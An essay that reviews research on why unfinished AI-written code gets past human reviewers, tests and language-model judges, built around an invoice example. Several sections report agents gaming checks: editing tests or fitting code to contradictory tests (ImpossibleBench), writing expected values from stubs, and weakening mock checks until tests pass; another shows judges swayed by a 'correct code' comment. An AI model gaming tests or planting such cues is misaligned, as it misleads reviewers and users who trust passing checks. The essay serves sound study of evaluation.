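The support so far for the idea that reviewers trust code that looks finished is mostly opinion rather than measurement. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label a sample of 3,100, and used the results to build by hand a theory of 26 concepts and 67 relationships. One writer they quote warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and others describe senior developers approving idiomatic code with subtle bugs. Some of these claims come from companies that sell review tools, and language models may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and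 colleagues acknowledge these problems and present their theory as a set of claims to test.

Practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey described the same danger. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written pull requests were harder to approve, 46 mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 64 mentioned code that doesn't fit the surrounding project, a problem that polish can also hide.

Psychologists have studied a more general version of this effect under the name of fluency, the ease with which people take in information. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz (1999), people judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often when the colour of the text made them easy to read. The colour had nothing to do with geography. If something similar happens in code review, clear names and a neat docstring could make a function seem more correct than it is. (Language-model judges have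 a comparable weakness for polish.)

Studies of programmers offer some indirect support. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Park and colleagues in which code with less nesting took less time to read, but whether the code was logically correct made no difference to reading time. Yabesi and colleagues also cite experiments in which readability and the author's reputation affected how much programmers trusted code. None of these studies measured whether reviewers accept tidy stubs more often than untidy ones.

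Reviewers have good reason to use polish as a clue when a person wrote the code, because someone who gives a function a helpful name, a full docstring and sensible error handling has usually thought about the body too. A game developer in the eye-tracking study reasoned similarly about odd-looking code, assuming that a human author who had gone to the trouble of writing it probably had a reason. The connection is much weaker with a language model, which can produce the name and docstring as easily for a stub as for a working function.

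The two explanations predict different review results for two faults in the invoice example. The function `get_rate` has a good name, typical structure and a docstring that describes its result as "the official daily rate". The refund branch raises `NotImplementedError`, and nobody who read it would mistake it for finished work. If polish misleads reviewers, they should approve `get_rate` much more often than the refund branch, whoever they think wrote the code. If trust in AI misleads them, labelling the code as AI-written should make them more likely to approve both.

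Singh and colleagues found that participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. On a simple fluency account, reviewers should trust complex code less because it is harder to read. Singh and colleagues had expected their result, reasoning that complexity adds mental load and uncertainty, which make a ready-made suggestion an attractive way out. The finding doesn't settle whether polish explains false acceptance, since reviewers could accept easy-looking code because checking seems unnecessary and difficult code because checking is too much work.

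A stub can escape notice when it is simple and the code around it is complicated. A reviewer who stops to think about the line `return 1.08` can see what it does. But in a pull request with hundreds of lines of complicated tax calculations, that reviewer may spend most of their effort on the calculations and welcome a short function that seems to need none. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by planting the same stub in simple and complex pull requests, with and without a polished docstring, and varying whether the code is labeled as written by a person or a model.

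### When an AI reviewer has already commented

The original theory of automation bias fits best where the machine gives an opinion on the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this with 29 developers, almost all of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small Python and Java programs, and the developers carried out 72 reviews under three conditions: working alone, starting from a review by GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers prepared the complete reviews themselves but presented them as automated.

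The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. That alone doesn't show they trusted it too much, because many of those issues may have been real. It is more telling that developers who started from an automated review mostly stayed with the lines it had flagged, while those working alone commented on widely varying parts of the programs. The developers who started from a review also reported more low-severity issues than those working alone, but no more high-severity ones.

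This matches the pattern behind errors of omission. An automated review adds findings but can also discourage reviewers from searching elsewhere, so they may overlook serious problems that it missed. There was less sign that developers accepted its findings blindly. Those who received the complete list of issues took as long as those who had no help, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. They would have finished sooner if they had accepted the comments without checking them.

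The experiment gave GPT-4 a one-line request for a detailed review, and current AI reviewers are much more capable. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, although some were logic bugs or documentation that didn't match the implementation. The mismatched documentation is most similar to a stub like `get_rate`, but the main results don't separate it from the other issues.

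Better AI reviewers could change the result in either direction. A tool that flags more of the serious defects would direct people's attention to them. But the older research suggests that people monitor a highly reliable system less closely, so they might search even less for the defects it still misses.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, compares what human and AI reviewers recommend. It doesn't repeat the earlier experiment. It finds that the two kinds of review complement each other, and concludes that AI review is useful as an extra check but doesn't save time, because people still have to do their own inspection and also verify the AI's comments. If human and AI reviewers tend to find different problems, a person who only follows up the AI's comments misses much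 of what a human review would have added.

Developers on GitHub also don't simply obey AI reviewers. In Zhong and colleagues' data, they adopted few of the reviewers' code suggestions. But a suggestion is easy to reject because it gives the developer something specific to evaluate. When an AI reviewer doesn't comment on a function, the developer has no suggestion to reject and can take the lack of comment as approval.

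The evidence therefore best fits a form of automation bias that affects where reviewers look and how closely. They tend to look where an automated review points, and they may look less closely after a long run of agents' pull requests that seemed fine. They don't appear to accept code much more readily because an AI wrote it, and many say they are warier of it. In the invoice example, a page of AI comments about `convert`, with none about `get_rate`, could affect the verdict more than telling the reviewer that an AI wrote `get_rate`, which would probably make little difference.

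## Why is missing work hard to see in a diff?

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, builds a diff by comparing two versions of a project's files. It groups nearby changes into blocks and by default adds three unchanged lines above and below each block, so that readers can tell where the change belongs. In the invoice example, the agent added two lines to an existing refund function, and that part of the diff would look roughly like this:

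```diff
 def refund(invoice, amount):
+    if invoice.currency != "USD":
+        raise NotImplementedError
     return send_refund(invoice, amount)
```

The plus signs mark new lines, and the other two lines are context. A reviewer on GitHub can expand the context or open the whole file, but the page shows the changes first.

Git builds a diff by comparing the old and new code, without any information about what the change was supposed to achieve. If the agent skipped part of the task, the two versions are identical there, so the diff shows nothing. A file that should have changed but didn't is absent. Unchanged code that calls a function whose behaviour has changed is also absent, unless it is within the few lines of context around an edit. If the agent writes a new function but never connects it to the program, the diff shows the whole function, and the reviewer has to notice that nothing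 else uses it.

The invoice diff shows the three faults in the agent's own code, but not the code of `save_rate`, an existing function that `convert` calls. The reviewer therefore can't tell from the diff what the company loses when a save fails. The export job doesn't appear in the diff at all, because the agent broke it without editing it.

Omissions are common in agents' work. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to resolve reported issues in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests. In 76 of the failed attempts, the agent had left out something necessary, such as a branch or a check. Another 16 contained no code changes, and 9 broke existing behaviour.

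These omissions include more than stubs, and some are subtle. In one, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject values that weren't true or false. It added a test and a check for whether the value was `not in (True, False)`. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the program still accepted 1. A reviewer would see a sensible check in the right place and would have to think of the missing case on their own.

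### People and missing information

Psychologists have found that animals and people learn more easily from something present than from something absent, which is known as the feature-positive effect. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that differed in one small feature, such as a dot. The pigeons learned well when the dot was on the display that earned them food. When the dot was on the other display, so that its absence meant food, they mostly kept pecking at both. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found the same effect in adults who had to work out what distinguished "good" patterns of symbols from bad ones. The task was much harder when the good patterns lacked a symbol than when they had an extra one.

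An experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) is closer to code review because it tested whether people noticed that a list was incomplete. Participants saw a chart of reasons a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, fuel system and ignition, and estimated the share of failures due to each. People who saw the full chart put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group, whose chart was missing three branches, should have put about 47% there, going by the first group's estimates, but put only 14%. Experienced mechanics did about as badly as everyone else, and asking people to consider what the chart had left out helped only partly.

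Consumer researchers such as Kardes and Sanbonmatsu later called this insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect." None of these experiments involved code, but a reviewer of the invoice diff is in a similar position to someone shown the shortened chart. The diff covers rates, conversion and refunds, which looks like a reasonable list of what multi-currency invoices need, and nothing on the screen suggests that they also need the accounting export.

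### Language models and missing information

Language models also have trouble with omissions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to name the missing lines. When the documents were diffs from GitHub pull requests, the best model had an F1 score of 40%. (F1 combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were right.) Models did far better at spotting additions. When Fu and colleagues instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into the diffs, all three models they tested scored at least 86%.

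Newer models may do much better. But the task was easier than code review in one important way, because the models could compare the copy with the complete original, and nobody reviewing an agent's pull request has a complete version of the feature.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to other pieces, because a gap contains no text for the model to attend to. When they put a placeholder wherever they had removed something, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since placeholders would make the gaps easier for almost any reader to find. The result suggests that a model would spot a `NotImplementedError` more readily than missing work that has no placeholder.

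Guo and colleagues tested reviewers on omissions in real patches. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accepted all nine omissions in one set when given only the patch. They report a catch rate of 27% for GPT-4.1, which probably means three of the eleven defective patches in the set, since no whole number out of nine gives 27%. They also collected 137 submissions in which agents had changed no code. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 64 of these, and GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" to 126.

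The most detailed comparison between omissions and other errors comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The study used pairs of notes that were identical except for one missing, added or altered fact, and measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would do this half the time. Eight versions of the judge scored between 79% and 94% when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one was missing.

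The study comes from Composo, a company that uses such judges. The eight versions did not allow extended reasoning. A judge from a different model family was somewhat better at flagging single notes, but the gap between omissions and other errors remained.

The judges had particular trouble when a fact removed from one part of the note still appeared in another. The best of the eight scored 69% when Fox and colleagues had removed every trace of the fact, but 53% when it was restated elsewhere. Code often contains similar traces. The docstring of `get_rate` mentions an official daily rate, and the pull request's description mentions full multi-currency support. Either could make a judge think the work is there.

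Asking a judge to look for omissions doesn't solve the problem. When Fox and colleagues told judges to check for completeness as well as accuracy, the judges flagged more notes, including more of the correct ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar result for models that reviewed lists of acceptable answers. A frontier model proposed missing answers more often than small models did, but its detection rate for real omissions was statistically indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate on complete lists.

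Human reviewers may share less of this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about equally well on omissions and false statements. Doctors know roughly what such a message should contain, which might make a missing item easier to notice. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the accounting system reads every invoice might notice missing work more easily than one who has just joined the company.

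### Showing the reviewer more code

Showing the reviewer more than the diff has had mixed results so far. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 pull requests with comments by human reviewers and tested eight models on 100 of them. No model found more than about 31% of the problems the reviewers had raised. All eight scored best overall when the prompt contained little beyond the diff and a summary of the changes. Scores fell when Kumar added surrounding code and related files. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, dropped from 0.190 to 0.135, and then to 0.122 when Kumar also added an outline of the tests. Kumar writes that every model got steadily worse with more context, but two Mistral models recovered slightly at the last step.

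This is weak evidence about missing work, because the models had little chance to report any. Kumar instructed them to raise only problems they could trace to a specific line in the prompt. The prompts also showed changes from at most four files, while the median pull request in the collection changed six. The answer key consisted of human comments, so a model got no credit for finding an omission that the human reviewers had missed.

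The surrounding code that Kumar added to the prompts may also have pushed out some of the diff. That code was supposed to take up at least 400 tokens (short pieces of text), but the prompts grew by only about 200. If some of the diff was cut, its absence would account for part of the drop in scores.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Its answer key has 1,505 review comments, many of them originally written by language models. Eighty engineers checked the comments and recorded how much of the project a reviewer needed to see to make each one. The diff was enough for 754 comments, 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 needed other files or information about the pull request. A comment about the forgotten export job would belong in the last group.

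Zhang and colleagues added three pieces of code from elsewhere in the project, picked by an embedding search, which compares texts by meaning. This changed each of the five models' F1 scores by less than one percentage point. They favour agents that explore the project and fetch their own context, but their results only partly support this. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked as an agent, 39.9% of its comments matched the answer key, up from 8.7% without extra code. But it found only 10.1% of the problems in the key, down from 42.9%, because it wrote far fewer comments. The other four models had lower F1 scores as agents.

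The case for agents rests partly on problems that can be found only by looking at the whole project. Most of the models had a smaller drop in performance on these problems when working as agents, and some did better on them than on problems visible in the diff. But the agents still found fewer of them in total. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 8.0% as an agent and 36.9% without any added code. These agents may have stopped too early or left too many suspected problems unreported, so the result doesn't rule out better tool-using judges.

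The choice of code shown alongside a diff also affects how useful a model's review is. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied 1,438 changes to Go code. They measured how often at least one of a model's comments led a second model to make exactly the revision that the human developers had made. This happened in 21.83% of cases with no extra code and 23.04% with 149 lines of randomly chosen code. The rate was 25.59% when the same amount of extra code came from the function around the change and similar passages in other files in the same commit. When they also added definitions and uses of the names in the changed lines, the rate fell to 24.87%.

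In one of their examples, similar code helped the model find a mistake. A developer's new function for deleting test resources used an old version of an interface. The model missed the problem until it was given the matching function for creating those resources, which used the newer version and suggested what the new function should have looked like. But the method searches for similar code only in files that the developer also changed, so it could not retrieve the untouched export job.

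Looking at more code may not help people find more defects, either. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 developers to review changes to a small Java game. Half saw the changes as one pull request and half as two, each with a single purpose. Those who saw two pull requests consulted more of the surrounding code and reported fewer false positives, but they found no more defects. The experiment was small and didn't measure missing work separately.

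### Telling the reviewer what to check

A reviewer can also look at how the agent did the work. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, collected 339 implementations of 113 programming tasks by coding agents, with their full trajectories. A language model compared each implementation with a hidden reference solution and wrote comments about its problems, 882 in all. Reviewing agents running GPT-5.6 Sol then examined the implementations, and Luo and colleagues measured recall, the share of the 882 comments that the reviewers also made:

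| What the reviewer received | Average recall, all comments | Average recall, comments explaining a test failure |
|---|---|---|
| Diff and repository ("diff-only") | 23.03% | 22.90% |
| The same, plus the full trajectory | 25.87% | not reported |
| The same, plus only the user's and agent's messages | 29.03% | 30.81% |
| The same, plus an organised map of the trajectory | 30.35% | 40.40% |

The "diff-only" reviewers could open any file in the repository, so they could have found an omission in a file that the agent hadn't changed. Their low recall suggests that access to the code wasn't enough. Giving reviewers the full trajectory raised recall in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and reviewing tool, and they read only about 10% of it.

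Reviewers in the map condition were told where to look. A model extracted the task's requirements, then used the trajectory to write questions about the implementation. It linked each priority question to a place in the code, a way the code might fail, and a check the reviewer could run. The largest gain was on comments that explained why an implementation had failed its tests, though there were only 51 of these.

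Luo and colleagues give an example from cattrs, a Python library that converts simple data into structured objects. Developers can register their own functions to convert particular types. An agent added a new way of converting incomplete data and wrote in its trajectory that these custom functions would still work. A reviewer read this claim and tested it by registering a function that always returned 999. The new code returned 1, so it was ignoring the custom function. The result looked like a valid conversion, much as the value `get_rate` returns looks like a valid rate.

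In this comparison, the "diff-only" reviewers didn't receive a description of the task, while every version of the trajectory included the user's request or information drawn from it. Missing work is very hard to recognise without knowing what the user wanted, so some of the improvement may come from the request alone. Luo and colleagues found that nearly all the questions in the maps also cited other parts of the trajectory, but they didn't test a reviewer who had only the diff, the repository and the request.

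The study also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. With the map, the median review cost $1.13 to $2.06, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for diff-only review. Giving reviewers only the messages cost $0.45 to $0.60 and achieved most of the overall gain.

Context seems to help most when it gives the reviewer something specific to check, which would explain why these studies appear to disagree. Kumar and Zhang and colleagues mostly added code without telling the model what to look for in it. Sun and colleagues included similar code for comparison, and Luo and colleagues used maps that contained questions. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and measures.

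Guo and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They deleted one necessary piece of logic from each correct patch, leaving code that still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of 15 such omissions without being told what was missing, and all of them when told. Llama-3.1-8B went from 7% to 100%. Adding an empty section to the prompt didn't have this effect, so the improvement came from the information, not the prompt's layout.

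Someone has to work out what is missing before they can name it, and a long list of possible omissions can make almost any patch look incomplete. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised but unchecked account of real patches, including work that might be missing, the model caught 91% of the defective patches in one set but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

Fox and colleagues had more success when they had a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one was in the note than when they asked what the note had left out. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones. A version that did everything in one prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The best of the eight ordinary judges, held to at most 10% false alarms, flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. Both fact-listing versions still missed most of the omissions, but they did much better than a general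 search for gaps.

The equivalent for code is to list the requirements and trace each one to the lines that meet it. Seven of Khojah and colleagues' participants did a less systematic version of this when they checked code against the prompt. Tracing the invoice feature's requirements could lead a reviewer to the constant rate and the unfinished refund branch. But the company asked only for multi-currency invoices and didn't mention accounting, so a list based on that request could easily leave out the export job. To find it, the reviewer would also have to ask which other parts of the system assume every invoice is in dollars.

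## Why do passing tests not rule out a stub?

A function that returns a constant can pass any single test, or any number of tests with the same expected answer. In the invoice pull request, a second test with a different exchange rate would rule out the constant 1.08, but it wouldn't rule out a function that looks up the two tested rates in a table. A long enough table can hold the answers to any finite number of tests.

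### How often a stub passes by luck

Suppose a tester picks currencies and dates at random from real invoices and looks up the correct rates independently. A stub that is right on a fraction q of these inputs passes n independent tests with probability qⁿ. A stub that always returns 1.08 might be right on a fifth of invoices, those in euros from days when the rate was about 1.08. It would then pass one test 20% of the time and all of three tests 0.8% of the time.

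Random tests are much worse at catching a partial stub than a complete one. If 95% of refunds are in dollars, a refund function that handles dollars correctly but only raises an error for euros is still right on 95% of inputs.

| Share of inputs the code gets right | Chance of passing 3 tests | Chance of passing 10 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | under 0.001% | 2 |
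| 95% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 59 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 299 |

Real tests are usually weaker than these figures suggest, because developers don't choose examples at random. Ten tests that all convert euros on 2 March reveal little more than one would. The formula also assumes that the tests check what the fault affects. The silent fallback in `convert` doesn't change the amount it returns, so tests on that amount can't reveal that the company has lost its record of the rate, however many there are.

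The formula fails completely when the expected answers come from the stub. An agent can write `get_rate`, run `convert` on 100 euros, see 108, and put 108 in the test. That test always passes with the stub in place, and so would a hundred more written the same way. If the true rate that day was 1.17, a correct version of `get_rate` would fail the test, and a developer who fixed the stub would appear to have broken something. Mann's threshold-signing project had tests of this kind. Practitioners told Rahman and colleagues that test coverage reassures them less when AI wrote the code, and they have good reason to be careful.

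### Tests that replace the feature

Some tests never run the feature they seem to cover. Testers often replace a component with a mock, a test double that returns answers the tester has chosen. This test of `convert` replaces both of the functions it calls:

```python
@patch("billing.save_rate")
@patch("billing.get_rate", return_value=1.25)
def test_convert_with_mocks(get_rate, save_rate):
    assert convert(100, "EUR", date(2026, 3, 2)) == 125
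```

While this test runs, any call to `get_rate` returns 1.25 without running the real function. The test checks the multiplication, but it passes whether `get_rate` works correctly, returns a constant or raises `NotImplementedError`. A reviewer who sees `get_rate` named in a passing test could easily assume that the test covers it.

Mocks can also expose faults that are hard to reach otherwise. A mock of `save_rate` that raises `StorageError` would let a tester see what `convert` does when the database rejects a write. Testers can also check how the code used the mock. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that should contact the bank again only after a timeout, with at most three attempts. In the test, a mock bank times out once and then approves the payment. A faulty version contacts the bank a third time, after the approval.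 It still returns the right answer, so the test finds the fault only if it checks that the function called the bank exactly twice.

How well agents write mocks matters because agents seem to write many of them. Hora and colleagues, cited by Ning and colleagues, studied more than 1.2 million commits and found that coding agents add mocks more often than human developers do.

To measure the quality of these mocks, Ning and colleagues took 165 complete sets of tests, 59 in Java and 106 in Python, and removed the mocks, the answers the mocks gave (which they call "stubs", in the testers' sense), and the checks on how the code had used the mocks. They then asked six language models and three coding agents to fill in the gaps. The models answered in a single pass, while the agents could run the tests and revise their work for up to five minutes. The features under test were real, finished code,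 so this is evidence about weak tests and not directly about stubbed implementations.

The first line for each language below shows how many of the completed tests passed. The others show how closely the new parts matched the originals, as F1 scores:

| | Six models, single pass | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Java:** tests passed | 56.2% | 81.0% |
| Choice of what to mock | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| Answers the mocks gave | 62.4% | 68.8% |
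| Checks on how the code used them | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| **Python:** tests passed | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Choice of what to mock | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Answers the mocks gave | 67.6% | 49.5% |
| Checks on how the code used them | 72.4% | 44.6% |

In Java, a small mistake in a type or name can stop a test from compiling, so being able to run the tests helped the agents a lot, but their mocks were only slightly closer to the originals. In Python, the agents' tests passed about as often as the models' but matched the originals much less closely.

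All three agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the fairest comparison is with that model working alone. In Python, DeepSeek reproduced 71.8% of the original checks in a single pass, while the agents built on it reproduced 42.0% on average. Of the three agents, mini-SWE-agent had the highest Python pass rate (96.0%) but reproduced the fewest checks (36.6%). Some agents ran out of time before they had a working answer, which may explain part of their lower average, but mini-SWE-agent rarely did.

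A likely explanation is that an agent works until its tests pass, and loose checks are easier to pass than strict ones. Ning and colleagues also found that giving agents more time raised their pass rates somewhat but didn't make their mocks more faithful.

A mock can differ from the original and still do its job, so Ning and colleagues also used mutation testing, which inserts small faults into working code and runs the tests after each one to see whether any test fails. Their faults repeated a call to another component, changed its arguments, dropped it, added a call that shouldn't be there, or swapped the order of two calls. They kept a fault only if the original tests caught it by checking how the code used its mocks and no check on the code's results caught it. The score was the share of these faults that the new tests also caught. The agents' tests scored no higher than the single-pass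 models' tests, despite their higher pass rates in Java.

A dropped call resembles unfinished work more than the other four kinds of fault do. If somebody deleted the line in `convert` that saves the exchange rate, the invoice test would still pass.

But mutation testing can also make a stub look well tested. If a tester changed the constant in `get_rate` from 1.08 to 1.09, the invoice test would fail, and the tester would count that as a fault caught. Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when the existing code changes, so tests that an agent wrote to match a stub can score very well.

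### Tests the agent can read

An agent that can read the tests can write code to fit them, even if somebody else wrote the tests. If a developer had written the invoice test before the agent started, `return 1.08` would have been a quick way to pass it.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this with tests that no honest solution could pass. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification, for example by requiring a prime-checking function to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Any pass therefore meant that the model had broken the specification or tampered with the tests.

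Models often passed tasks from real software projects, but passed short programming problems much less often. When one expected answer in each task was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-project tasks and 2.9% of the short problems. Some models mostly edited the tests despite being told not to, while others often wrote code that passed the tests in ways the specification didn't allow.

The wording of the instructions mattered a lot on the short problems. In a version where the tests also contradicted each other, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the software projects, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks, presumably because seeing the tests also helps with honest work.

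The rates come from 2025 models given contradictory tasks, so they don't show how often agents do this when a correct solution can pass. The results still show why the qⁿ calculation doesn't apply to tests the agent has read. The calculation treats the tests as a random sample of inputs, but an agent that has read them can write code that is correct only on those inputs.

### Hidden tests compared with human review

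Tests that the agent didn't write and hasn't seen avoid most of these problems. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such tests with manual review of the same pull requests. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests from the original human pull requests. The tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average.

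One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting emoji or other multi-part characters. Its 26 human-written test cases are an example of good tests that catch a stub returning a constant. A stub that always returned an empty string would pass the cases where the input is empty or the starting point is beyond the end of the text, because an empty string is correct there. It would fail the emoji, Hindi and Chinese cases, which expect various non-empty answers. METR counted an attempt as successful only if it passed every case.

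The agent's attempts passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

| Problem found in review | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
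| Documentation missing or incorrect | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other code quality problems | 50% | 64% |

This result suggests that passing tests is some evidence that no functionality is missing, though people often cite it as proof that passing tests means little. Every pull request that failed the tests had a fault in its core functionality, compared with only one of the four that passed. The other work METR wanted done was mostly on tests, documentation and style. Four pull requests are far too few to estimate a rate, and METR deliberately chose tasks with thorough tests, which many projects lack.

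A larger follow-up by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source Python projects in which tests decide whether a fix counts as correct. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, about 265 of which had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code. It also mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

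After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests. On the same adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points higher when tests decided than when maintainers did. This happened even though METR had told the maintainers that the code had passed an automated test-based check, which might have made them more lenient. But the models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would.

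Some of the rejected pull requests didn't solve the reported problem, while others broke different code or were merely badly written. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also produced more code that passed the tests and failed at its main purpose. The main change with Claude 4 Opus was that more pull requests passed the tests and had only quality problems. METR didn't count stubs separately, so a pull request rejected for core functionality could have contained a stub or an ordinary bug.

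Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI points out that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. This seems to have been less common in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

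### A benchmark that checks more than tests

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The benchmark is meant to assess whether code is fit to merge, not only whether it passes tests. More than 20 open-source maintainers built its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each solution with hidden tests and criteria written by the maintainers, and a solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero.

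While developing each task, its author imitates a lazy programmer and tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, which is close to planting a stub to see whether the grader accepts it. If the solution passes, the author improves the criteria. Lu and colleagues don't report how often these attempts succeeded, which would have helped show how many stubs ordinary tests let through.

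FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. This catches tests that pass whether or not the agent has done anything. It wouldn't catch the test in the invoice example, which fails on the old code because `convert` doesn't exist yet and passes once the agent adds the stub. The hidden tests would have to catch the stub.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and more blockers than the previous version, and scores are lower. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, down from 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Grok 4.7 fell much further, from 47.6% to 28.6%.

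These scores don't measure how often work is unfinished, because a finished feature can also score zero. In one of the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For longer warnings, it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer had made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

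The newer version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers unstated requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Cognition introduced these criteria to catch solutions that deal with the request superficially and leave serious faults behind. The tasks also grew in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in scores comes from this change.

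Cognition's audits often found edge cases that even the maintainers' own merged solutions had missed, and in one case a security vulnerability. Cognition's reference solution now differs from the merged code in 80% of the tasks.

Forgetting the export job in the invoice example is a failure of thoroughness. The project's existing tests will keep passing if they export only dollar invoices.

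## Why do language-model judges pass incorrect code?

When tests can't determine whether code does what somebody asked for, teams often use a language-model judge. The simplest kind reads the code without running it, so it has to infer from the text what the code would do. Its prompt contains the task, the code, and sometimes a list of criteria, and it replies with reasoning and a verdict. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build business software, grades some of its criteria this way. It sends Claude Sonnet 4.5 a single request containing the criteria and a piece of evidence, such as a listing of the project's code or a screenshot, and the model returns a score and a brief explanation.

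A judge can find many faults by reading code alone. If it traces the invoice code step by step, it can find that `get_rate` returns 1.08 for every currency. It must then determine whether that is wrong, and the function's name and docstring suggest that it isn't. Docstrings are presumably accurate in most of the code that language models are trained on, so a judge, like a human reviewer, has some reason to rely on them.

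A judge may also lack context about the rest of the project. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) looked at why judges passed functions that failed their tests. The second most common reason, at 32% of cases, was that the judge lacked the context to recognize that a correct function had to use particular objects or other code from the project. If the invoice company already had a service that supplied official rates, a judge that couldn't see it couldn't determine that `get_rate` should call it.

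### Six changes that don't affect what the code does

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, by Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed test of how code's appearance affects judges. They collected one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each of 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages. They removed all comments, then made six changes, one at a time, that did not alter how the program behaved. Six models from 2024 and early 2025, since replaced by newer ones, reasoned step by step and judged every version from only the task description and the code.

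These are the results for GPT-4o on the Python solutions:

| Change to the code | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| A comment implying an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| One added function that nothing calls | 77.7% | 32.8% |
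| A comment implying a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the incorrect solutions before any change, and the two-word comment raised that to almost half. The comment had a similar effect on the other judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate for incorrect Python solutions rose from 19.3% to 34.7%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 16.5% to 41.9%. Larger models weren't reliably less affected, and the misleading task descriptions affected GPT-4o more than they affected its smaller version.

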